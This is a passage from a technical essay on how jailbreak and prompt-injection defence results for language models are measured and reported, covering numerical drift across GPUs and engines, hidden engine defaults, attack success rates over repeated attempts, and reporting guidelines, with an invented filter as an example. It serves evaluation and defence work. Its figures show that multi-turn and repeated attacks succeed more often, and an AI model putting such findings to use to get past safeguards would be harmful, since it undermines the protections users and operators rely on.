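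$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 \to 1.0078, \qquad (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 \to 1.$$

Adding the two small numbers together first gives a sum large enough to round the total up, but adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1 because each is too small to change it.

A model computes the score of each possible next token from sums with thousands of terms. A GPU splits each sum into parts, adds up the parts at the same time and then combines them. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), the software picks different kernels (the small programs that run on a GPU) for different types of GPU, and these kernels add the terms in different orders. The GPU's matrix circuits also round differently between GPU generations.

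Other people's requests can change the order too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the number of requests in a batch affects how the kernels split their sums. This variation is mostly deterministic. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and gets identical results. A tester who runs one prompt alone may therefore see the same answer each time, but a different one on a busy server. However, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, got different texts from repeated runs of a single prompt on an H100 until they switched off one of its standard software routines.

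Testers often use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the token with the highest score, to remove randomness, but the output can still change when two tokens are nearly tied. In the H100 test, one token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest change that BF16 can represent at that size. Another token then had the highest score, and the rest of the text changed because a model chooses each token based on the ones before it.

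Near-ties are uncommon, but long answers contain many tokens. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. From their measurements of how close the top two tokens are, and how far a change of GPU moves them, the chance that any one token changes is roughly 0.3%. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the chance of at least one change is then

$$1-(1-0.003)^L,$$

which is 26% for 100 tokens and 95% for 1,000. In the tests themselves, between 31% and 100% of the maths and science problems, depending on the model and benchmark, got a different text on at least one pair of GPUs.

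Different wording in a model's response does not necessarily change the verdict, since a reworded refusal is still a refusal. Only experiments can show how much this variation affects the success rate.

### One model in six programs

Pape and colleagues timed five engines and the transformers library, and also compared their answers. They ran five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks covering maths, science, factual questions and programming. As in the timing tests, they ran one request at a time on an H100. They used greedy decoding and repeated each run with 12 random seeds.

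The largest difference was on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning, scored 78.5% in transformers and 61.9% in Ollama, a spread of 16.6 points. On L40 GPUs, the spread between the best and worst programs was 17.2 points. Most spreads were much smaller, with a median of 3.3 points across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and five were below half a point.

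Changes in individual answers can also cancel out in the overall score. DeepSeek's final answers in Ollama and transformers differed on 27.4% of the maths problems, but its scores differed by only 16.6 points.

Pape and colleagues then gave two of the models adversarial prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark built around 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The attack success rates were:

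| Software | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| transformers | 48.9% | 2.0% |
| llama.cpp | 48.2% | 2.0% |
| LMDeploy | 47.3% | 2.0% |
| Ollama | 42.9% | 2.0% |
| SGLang | 47.1% | 2.0% |
| vLLM | 51.8% | 2.0% |

DeepSeek's rate varied by 8.9 points. Variation between runs doesn't explain this, because the standard deviation over the 12 seeds was at most 1.3 points for any program. Llama's rate was 2.0% in all six programs. Llama may refuse so firmly that it rarely comes close to a tie between refusing and complying, which would explain why small numerical changes didn't affect its rate.

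The lower success rate with Ollama is weak evidence that Ollama makes DeepSeek safer. The model also became much worse at maths with Ollama, so it may have given poorer answers to the harmful requests, which a judge is less likely to count as successes. The test shows that the success rate can change by several points for a model with no added defence, but a guardrail could make that change larger or smaller.

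### Hidden defaults and numerical drift

To find the causes, Pape and colleagues changed one feature of an engine at a time and repeated the maths and science tests. The table gives some of the resulting changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | DeepSeek, maths | DeepSeek, science | Llama, maths | Llama, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove Ollama's added start token | +7.4 | +2.0 | +8.3 | +4.5 |
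| Turn off Ollama's repetition penalty | +11.7 | +1.5 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Remove LMDeploy's added start token | +4.7 | 0.0 | – | – |
| Turn off Ollama's prefix caching | −0.5 | +3.5 | −1.1 | +1.0 |
| Turn off vLLM's CUDA Graphs | +0.2 | −1.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Change how LMDeploy breaks ties | +0.1 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

The first three rows concern hidden defaults. Ollama puts a start-of-text token before the prompt, even when the tester has already formatted the prompt and selected raw input. It also applies a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. This hurts performance in maths, where solutions have to repeat numbers and terms. For DeepSeek, the two corrections add up to 19 points, more than the total gap of 16.6, so their effects must overlap.

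The last three rows show numerical drift. Prefix caching, for example, makes the engine process a prompt in pieces, which changes the order in which numbers are added. These effects are smaller and have no consistent direction. The largest, 3.5 points, is seven of the 198 science questions.

The hidden defaults are a more serious problem than drift when comparing defences, because drift tends to average out over many prompts, while an unwanted start token can push most results the same way. But defaults are easier to fix, because a tester who knows about them can align the prompts and settings. Pape and colleagues ran these ablations only on the maths and science benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of the 8.9-point range in ASR, which falls to 4.7 points without Ollama, comes from Ollama's defaults.

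A hidden default can also look like a hardware effect. Cooper and colleagues noticed that Llama 3.2's standard prompt format includes a date. When their tests ran past midnight, the GPUs received different prompts, and up to 37.6% of problems produced different texts on GPUs whose outputs would otherwise have matched.

#### Other tasks and other defaults

In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (August 2026), Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues examined whether the type of task matters. They ran three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters in five frameworks on one RTX 3090, using four tests of factual knowledge and two of social bias.

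With greedy decoding, moving from transformers to Ollama changed the Llama model's scores by an average of 5.5 points and those of Google's Gemma by 1.0. LangChain runs on top of transformers and uses the same weights, but it still changed Llama's scores by 4.9 points. Because the arithmetic is the same, that change must come from how LangChain handles the prompt.

When Masoudian and colleagues left each framework on its default settings, the variance between frameworks was about 2.6 times as large. They attribute 39% of this larger variance to the frameworks themselves and the rest to random sampling and unequal defaults, though they say the split isn't exact. The default limit on answer length could invalidate a jailbreak test by itself. By default, vLLM stops after 16 tokens and transformers after 20, while Ollama has no limit. An answer of 16 tokens can hardly contain usable instructions,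 so with a strict judge almost any defence would seem to work in vLLM.

Masoudian and colleagues conclude that factual tests are more sensitive to the framework than bias tests. Under greedy decoding, however, this was true of only one of the three models, and the difference came mainly from the default settings. Neither kind of test involves harmful requests, so the result is little help in predicting which attack success rates will change.

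### GPU type, GPU count and batch size

Yuan and colleagues kept the engine fixed and varied the hardware. They compared 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. In BF16 with greedy decoding, more than 90% of DeepSeek's answers to 500 maths problems diverged between set-ups at some point.

The scores varied much less. On those 500 problems, DeepSeek's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.0 point across the 12 set-ups. On AIME'24, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, or about three answers, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, which writes much shorter answers, the standard deviations were 0.9 and 1.9 points, respectively.

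There is less evidence about refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) reports no overall effect from changing which requests share a batch, in a test that could detect a shift of 4.7 points. A few verdicts flipped, more often towards unsafe answers, and these flips disappeared with kernels whose results don't depend on the batch. Batching can therefore change some safety results, but it seems unlikely to change the ranking of defences whose results clearly differ.

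Drift probably affects some guardrails more than others. A guardrail that answers with a single token would change its verdict on about 0.3% of prompts after a move to another GPU, if near-ties are as common in it as in Cooper and colleagues' models. A guardrail that first writes hundreds of tokens of reasoning has many more chances to diverge.

### Answer length and measured delay

A different set-up can change the length of a model's answers, and therefore the measured delay. In Pape and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek's answers to the science questions were on average over 9,000 tokens shorter in Ollama than in transformers. At 100 tokens per second, those extra tokens take over 90 seconds to generate, far longer than the delay most filters add.

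Even a change of batch size can hide a filter's delay. Across Yuan and colleagues' 12 set-ups, the length of DeepSeek's answer to a given maths problem had an average standard deviation of about 2,800 tokens. If a team times all 500 problems without a filter, then again with a filter and a different batch size, and the lengths vary independently, the difference between the two mean lengths has a standard error of at least 175 tokens. At 100 tokens per second, that is about 1.8 seconds, so the team couldn't detect a filter that adds 0.06 seconds. With Llama 3.1 8B, the standard error would still be about 0.08 seconds, which is another reason to time filters separately.

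### What repeatable answers cost

Qi and colleagues tested how often a request gets the same text when only the other requests in its batch change. With ordinary batching and greedy decoding, 53% of pairs of runs matched. Resending a failed jailbreak to a busy server may therefore produce a new answer, so a repeat can count as another attempt even with greedy decoding.

Their remedy, BlockLock, published in November 2026, keeps the shape of the calculation fixed. Its main version pads each prompt to one of several standard lengths and always uses the same batch size, so the GPU adds numbers in the same order whatever the other requests contain. Each protected request then got the same text in every run. Averaged over eight datasets, this added 5.4–6.9% to the processing time in vLLM and 0.5–0.8% in PyTorch, although one other workload took 43.5% longer.

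The alternative in vLLM is a batch-invariant mode, whose kernels add numbers in the same order for any batch size. In the same tests, it increased the time by 118% to 150%. Gond, Kamath and colleagues argue in *LLM-42* that such kernels slow down every request, including those that don't need repeatable answers. Switching off batching would also work, but they say it severely reduces throughput.

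BlockLock's guarantee holds only while the GPU model, the number of GPUs and the batch size stay the same, so it can help a team repeat its own results but not match those of a laboratory with different equipment. Yuan and colleagues suggest calculating in 32-bit precision to match results across equipment. With 32-bit precision, 2.2% of DeepSeek's maths answers diverged, down from over 90%, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They also propose LayerCast, a version that uses less memory by storing the parameters in 16 bits and calculating in 32.

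Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, goes further by fixing the order of addition in most of the model's calculations on all three of their GPU types. With ReproFuse, the model produced different texts on different GPUs for at most 0.08% of problems, and the system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

Deterministic modes can distort overhead figures. In one of Qi and colleagues' tests, a group of four short replies took 0.87 seconds in standard vLLM and 2.03 seconds in batch-invariant mode. If a filter adds 0.06 seconds in both cases, its overhead falls from 6.9% to 3.0%. A team that wants repeatable success rates should therefore measure delays separately, in the mode operators will use.

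A deterministic run is repeatable but not necessarily representative, because it always gives the same one of several answers that the model might have given on other equipment. It also repeats any mistake, such as an extra start token, every time. Yuan and colleagues prefer several runs with random sampling, reported with error bars, and recommend 32-bit precision for teams that rely on a single greedy run. For DeepSeek on AIME'24 in BF16, averaging 64 sampled runs instead of 16 reduced the standard deviation between set-ups from 1.7 points to 0.4.

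### When the variation matters

If a paper tests all its defences on the same set-up, any engine effect will often be similar for each. Pape and colleagues found that their models ranked in the same order as in transformers in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception involved two models only 2.5 points apart. Defences could behave differently from models, especially if one defence runs a second model with its own prompt format. Still, large gaps within a table should usually remain after a change of engine.

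Comparisons between papers are more vulnerable to hardware and software effects. The invented defences A and C have average success rates of 22% and 18%, and an engine effect of 8.9 points could produce or reverse that gap. The same applies to the four best guardrails in Wang and colleagues' table, whose averages are within 1.3 points of each other. The 28-point gap between two of those guardrails against the X-Teaming attack is much less likely to result from such an effect, since it is three times the largest that Pape and colleagues found on an attack success rate.

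Sampling error can be just as large. With 100 prompts, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. If two papers each used their own 100 prompts, the difference between their rates would have to be about 14 points to be statistically significant, so a difference of 8.9 points could easily be due to chance.

Running the same prompts on two engines allows a more sensitive test, because only the prompts with different outcomes matter. Suppose nine of 100 attacks succeeded only in vLLM and none succeeded only in Ollama. Equivalent engines would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.4% of the time. If 20 attacks succeeded only in vLLM and 11 only in Ollama, there would be the same nine-point difference in average success rates, but equivalent engines would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

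Using more prompts reduces sampling error but not the effect of a hidden default. With 1,000 prompts in each paper, a difference of 4.4 points would be statistically significant, and a reader might attribute it to a better defence when the engine had caused it. The sample is usually the first thing to doubt in a test with 100 prompts, but when a large test shows a small gap, it matters more whether both teams used the same engine and settings.

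## What papers disclose and what reporting guidelines ask for

Readers can tell whether two teams used the same engine and settings only if both teams report them. Surveys of published papers show that many teams don't.

### Surveys of published papers

Van der Kouwe and colleagues read 50 papers on software defences from four leading security conferences to find out how common the 22 flaws on their list were. Two people classified each paper independently and initially disagreed about eight. The table gives some of the counts, each out of the papers to which that flaw could apply.

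| Flaw | 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the hardware | 4 of 16 | 7 of 34 |
| No software versions | 5 of 16 | 7 of 34 |
| Wrong average of overhead ratios | 0 of 5 | 12 of 24 |
| No measure of variation | 13 of 16 | 25 of 34 |
| Running time as the only cost | 6 of 16 | 17 of 34 |

They counted any average of ratios other than the geometric mean as wrong, which is stricter than an operator interested in total time would need. Only one of the 50 papers had no flaws, and the papers averaged five each.

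These papers are old and concern ordinary software. They are mainly of interest now because so little changed between 2010 and 2015. Flaws or unclear methods affected 30% of the applicable cases in both years. Heiser, one of the team, published a list of such flaws on the web in 2010. The list had no visible effect, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest improvement.

A later survey, *The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), covers 183 papers on defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and triggers with a particular pattern in the input. Nearly all the papers came from nine AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 80% came with code, and about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. About 65% of the papers from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences reported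 an ASR, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported accuracy on clean inputs. Few papers reported a running time.

Some papers have a good reason to omit the success rate. For example, a paper on a defence that detects poisoned training data may instead report how much of that data was found. Omitting clean accuracy is harder to justify, because a defence can stop a backdoor by ruining the model.

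Abad and colleagues also found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on the small images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs. When they ran a selection of defences themselves, several that did well on the small images failed on ImageNet-1K. Only Metasift kept the ASR at or below 1% on ImageNet-1K while the model still labelled roughly 66–80% of clean images correctly.

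The largest survey, by Pape and colleagues, is about engines. They started with more than 35,000 papers from five machine-learning and language conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 9,018 papers whose authors had run open text models on their own machines. They used the same language model to look for engine names and code links, and people checked random samples of its output.

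- 6,761 papers (75%) gave a link to code or a project page.
- Of the 2,257 papers without a link, 820 (36%) named the engine.
- 6,098 of the links led to repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Of these repositories, 3,860 (63%) specified the software environment, 1,778 contained code but no specification, and 460 were deleted, empty or had only documentation.

The 3,860 repositories with a specification amount to 43% of all 9,018 papers. The share of papers whose engine a reader could identify may be lower, because a specification may list a package without its version, or higher, because Pape and colleagues didn't inspect the 663 links that led elsewhere and give the rate of naming the engine in the text only for papers without usable code.

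Even a working repository may omit what a reader needs. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers on jailbreaks often defined ASR ambiguously and that the code often left out the calculation. Software also goes out of use. Of 200 engines that Pape and colleagues listed in January 2026, 44 had gone six months without a change to their main code. Authors can protect readers against this by saving a container, a package that holds the engine and everything it depends on.

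### How laboratories and public benchmarks report attacks

Companies that develop chatbots describe their safety tests in system cards, which can be much longer than a research paper. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has 212 pages and splits prompt-injection results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the attack never succeeded in 200 attempts. Against an agent that operates a graphical interface, the results were:

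| Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | – |
| 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

This format supports conclusions that a single score can't. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost always succeed, so the 78.6% suggests that some of the attacker's goals were much harder than others. Averaging the coding and graphical settings at 200 attempts would give 39.3%, which is far from the rate in either setting.

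TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures for direct and indirect attacks separately. The GPT-5.6 version called Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. The average failure rate for indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material that the model reads, was 3.77%. Separating the two is useful because the indirect rate is about 75 times the direct rate. But both are shares of attempts, so readers can't compare OpenAI's 3.77% with Anthropic's 57.1%, which is a rate for 200 attempts.

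The same company may use different formats for different audiences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection. In an announcement about Astra, OpenAI gave one figure for its set of cyber jailbreak tests, reporting that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure shows a large improvement overall, but not whether any single technique still works well.

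The newest cards, from November 2026, also have separate sections on attacks. Anthropic's covers prompt injection against agents separately, according to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's covers jailbreak robustness in two places, according to the list in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

#### Scores that emphasise the worst attacks

OpenAI's evaluations hub, a web page of test results, uses a measure that falls between an average and a union rate. It is called goodness@0.1, and it measures how safe the model is against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. Suppose there are $k$ techniques, $m = k/10$ of them make up the top tenth, and $c_i$ of the $k$ succeed on prompt $i$. If every outcome is a plain success or failure, then

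$$1-\text{goodness@0.1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\!\left(\frac{c_i}{m},\,1\right).$$

With ten techniques, the right-hand side is exactly the union rate. With more, it can be much lower. If one of 30 techniques always succeeds against a model and the other 29 never do, the model's goodness@0.1 is 67%, although an attacker who tries all 30 would always succeed. The average ASR would be only 3.3%, so goodness@0.1 is still far more informative, but readers need to know $k$ to interpret it.

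Public benchmarks vary just as much. The Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, reports attack success rates by number of attempts. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the results, gives Claude Mythos Preview a rate of 0.1% for one attempt and near zero for 100, across 19 scenarios. Opus 4.6's rate was about 18% for one attempt.

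AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, instead gives each chatbot one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Most of the grades depend on how often the chatbot gives unsafe answers compared with reference models, so changing the reference models could change a grade. MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark reports the drop in the share of safe answers under attack. Readers need the starting share to interpret this drop, because a model that falls from 70% to 65% is much less safe under attack than one that falls from 99% to 89%, even though its drop is smaller.

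### What the guidelines ask for

No single guideline covers everything that a defence paper should report. The table shows where some of the main items come from.

| Item | Who asks for it |
|---|---|
| Outcome for each prompt | Pape and colleagues |
| Precise definition of success, including the attempt rule | Chouldechova and colleagues |
| Judge accuracy for each system and attack | Chouldechova and colleagues |
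| Hardware and software versions | Pape and colleagues, van der Kouwe and colleagues |
| Numerical precision and prompt format | Pape and colleagues |
| Variation between runs | Pape and colleagues, van der Kouwe and colleagues |
| Running time with and without the defence | van der Kouwe and colleagues, Abad and colleagues |
| Memory | van der Kouwe and colleagues |
| Effect of the defence when nobody attacks | Abad and colleagues |

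The name of an attack isn't enough to identify it either. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested 102 attacks on nine image classifiers, with the same limit on how often each attack could run the model. Their optimality score measures how close an attack comes to the best result any tested attack achieved. On CIFAR-10, an attack called APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts. A team that used the weaker version would overrate its defence, and a reader who saw only "APGD" in the paper couldn't tell which version the team had used.

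Pape and colleagues do not list batch size by name, although a careful author might include it under "relevant optimization settings". They sent one request at a time to avoid the effects of batching, which conflicts with van der Kouwe and colleagues' call for a fully loaded machine. A team should therefore report the batch size it used to measure success rates separately from the one it used to measure delays.

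Advice on choosing attacks also conflicts. Abad and colleagues prefer a diverse selection to a long one. Van der Kouwe and colleagues warn that overall figures aren't comparable when papers run different subsets of a benchmark. A team can follow both pieces of advice by running a complete public set of attacks, adding its own, and averaging the two groups separately.

The checklist that authors complete for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, includes questions about error bars and about the type of processor, memory and running time needed to reproduce each experiment. It has no question about overhead. A team could answer the computing question fully by writing that its experiments took 300 hours on one H100, without mentioning how much longer users wait because of the defence.

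### A model report

The example below uses an invented defence, D, a 1-billion-parameter filter that reads every prompt to the chatbot Llama 3.1 8B. The testers ran three attacks on the same 200 harmful requests, with up to five attempts at each.

| Attack | No defence, five attempts | D, first attempt | D, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised text (static) | 48% | 1% | 3% |
| Translated requests (static) | 30% | 2.5% | 5% |
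| Multi-turn conversation (adaptive) | 70% | 15.5% | 35% |
| Average | 49.3% | 6.3% | 14.3% |
| At least one attack succeeds | 82% | 18% | 39% |

The rest of the report explains how the testers got these figures and what D costs.

| Item | Entry for D | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker knows how D works, sees every reply and has five attempts per request | Comparing D with a defence that faced a weaker attacker |
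| Attack code | Source, version and settings for each attack | Crediting D for a faulty or badly tuned attack |
| Untested attacks | No adaptive optimised text or translation | Taking 3% as the rate for an attacker who adjusts to D |
| Prompts | The same 200 requests throughout, and how the team chose them | Mistaking easier prompts for a better defence |
| Attempt rule | Success if any of five attempts gets a harmful reply | Comparing a first-attempt rate with a five-attempt rate |
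| Judge | Name, version and temperature. People confirmed all 382 successes and found no missed ones in 60 failures per system, 20 for each attack | Mistaking the judge's errors for protection |
| Harmless requests | D blocked 12 of 1,000 everyday requests and 58 of 1,000 that look toxic | Rewarding a defence that blocks nearly everything |
| Hardware | One H100 for chatbot and filter, and the CPU model | Mistaking a faster machine for a faster defence |
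| Engine | vLLM 0.10.2 for both, a container, and the exact tokens sent | Mistaking a hidden default for an effect of D |
| Precision | BF16 for both models | Comparing D's overhead with one measured on a 4-bit chatbot |
| Batch size and load | Attacks: one request at a time. Delays: 1 and 32 users | Presenting throughput as the delay that users see |
| Added delay | Median 18 ms with 1 user, 31 ms with 32. 99th percentile 40 ms and 120 ms | Hiding the slowest cases |
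| Undefended times | With 1 user, 21 ms to the first token and 1.9 s for 200 tokens | Making the percentage look small by testing long replies |
| Memory | 2 GB for the filter's parameters | Overlooking speed gained by using more memory |
| Repeated runs | Average ASR 13.7–15.0% over three runs. Median delay 17–19 ms over five, alternating with undefended runs | Mistaking variation between runs for a difference between defences |
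| Outcome file | Success or failure for every request, attack and attempt | Leaving readers unable to calculate a union rate or run a paired test |

With one user, D's 18 milliseconds are about 1% of the time for a 200-token reply, but they raise the wait for the first token by 86%.

If D guarded a model on another company's servers, the team couldn't report the chatbot's hardware, engine or precision. Pape and colleagues ask authors in that position to report the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, every setting they sent, and any fingerprint the service returns to identify its current configuration. Teams that use a router, a service that passes requests on to various providers, should also record which provider answered each request and whether the router retried any.

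### Objections to fuller reporting

#### Computing cost

Most of the entries for D take no work to obtain, because the team already knows them. Van der Kouwe and colleagues similarly say that hardware details, software versions, averages and measures of variation should take "almost no time (and space)" to add.

Repeated runs take time. D's three runs, with and without the filter, come to 18,000 attempts. At 1.9 seconds per reply, and with five replies in each multi-turn attempt, they would take about 22 hours on one GPU. The human check involves about 1,000 replies, or roughly two working days at a minute each. Other fields need more computing time. The 2,798 successful experiments that Abad and colleagues count took more than 170 days of computing, about an hour and a half each. Constructing optimised text can also take a great deal of computing, but a static attack can be constructed once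 and reused in every later run.

A team that can't do everything should probably add prompts before it adds runs. With 200 prompts, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, well above the variation between repeated runs in Pape and colleagues' jailbreak test. A run on a second engine would also be more useful than a third run on the first, because it could reveal a hidden default.

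#### Closed models that change

A provider can replace a model without notice, so the test may be impossible to repeat a month later. Published figures can also change. The GPT-5.6 rate of 0.05%, for example, comes from an August update to the system card. Pape and colleagues' answer is to describe such results as time-dependent and to repeat important tests.

Authors can also alternate defended and undefended requests, so that a change in the model partway through affects both about equally. If they save the replies, other researchers can apply a different judge after the model is no longer available. When the defence is a separate input filter, anyone with the filter and the saved prompts can check its verdicts without the chatbot. These steps preserve the comparison that the paper is about, although they don't make the original success rate reproducible.

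#### Harm from releasing attacks

Abad and colleagues want every paper on backdoor attacks or defences to come with source code. Releasing the code or prompts for jailbreaks that still work on a public service could directly help attackers.

Authors can publish success indicators without the prompts. One line of D's outcome file might read "request 17, multi-turn, attempt 3, success", with the request's number taken from a public benchmark. A reader can use such lines to calculate the union rate and the rate for fewer attempts, and to make a paired comparison with another defence, without learning how to word an attack. Readers can't check the judge without the replies, which may be the most dangerous part to publish. A team could share the replies with vetted researchers, or at least publish the results of its own manual check of the judge.

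A harder objection is that the rates themselves are useful to attackers, who can learn from D's table to use long conversations. For a live product, that risk may justify delaying publication while the company fixes the weakness. It is a poor reason to publish only the 14.3% average, since operators would then install D without knowing about the 35% rate, while attackers could find the weakness by trying a few methods.

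#### Page limits

D's two tables would fit on about one page, and the second could go in an appendix. The outcome file for one run of both systems holds 6,000 zeros and ones, about 6 kilobytes. The rates for each attack and the attempt rule should stay in the main text, because many readers will never open the appendix.

#### Authors may ignore the guidelines

The 2010 list of benchmarking flaws shows that good advice can go unread. Van der Kouwe and colleagues recommend that reviewers demand revisions for the most serious flaws. They estimate that if all the authors had followed a short list of priorities, nine of the 50 papers would have been flawless instead of one, and the average number of flaws would have fallen from 4.6 to 1.7. A conference could get some of that benefit by adding one question to its checklist about how much time and memory the proposed method adds and which machine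 the authors used to measure this.
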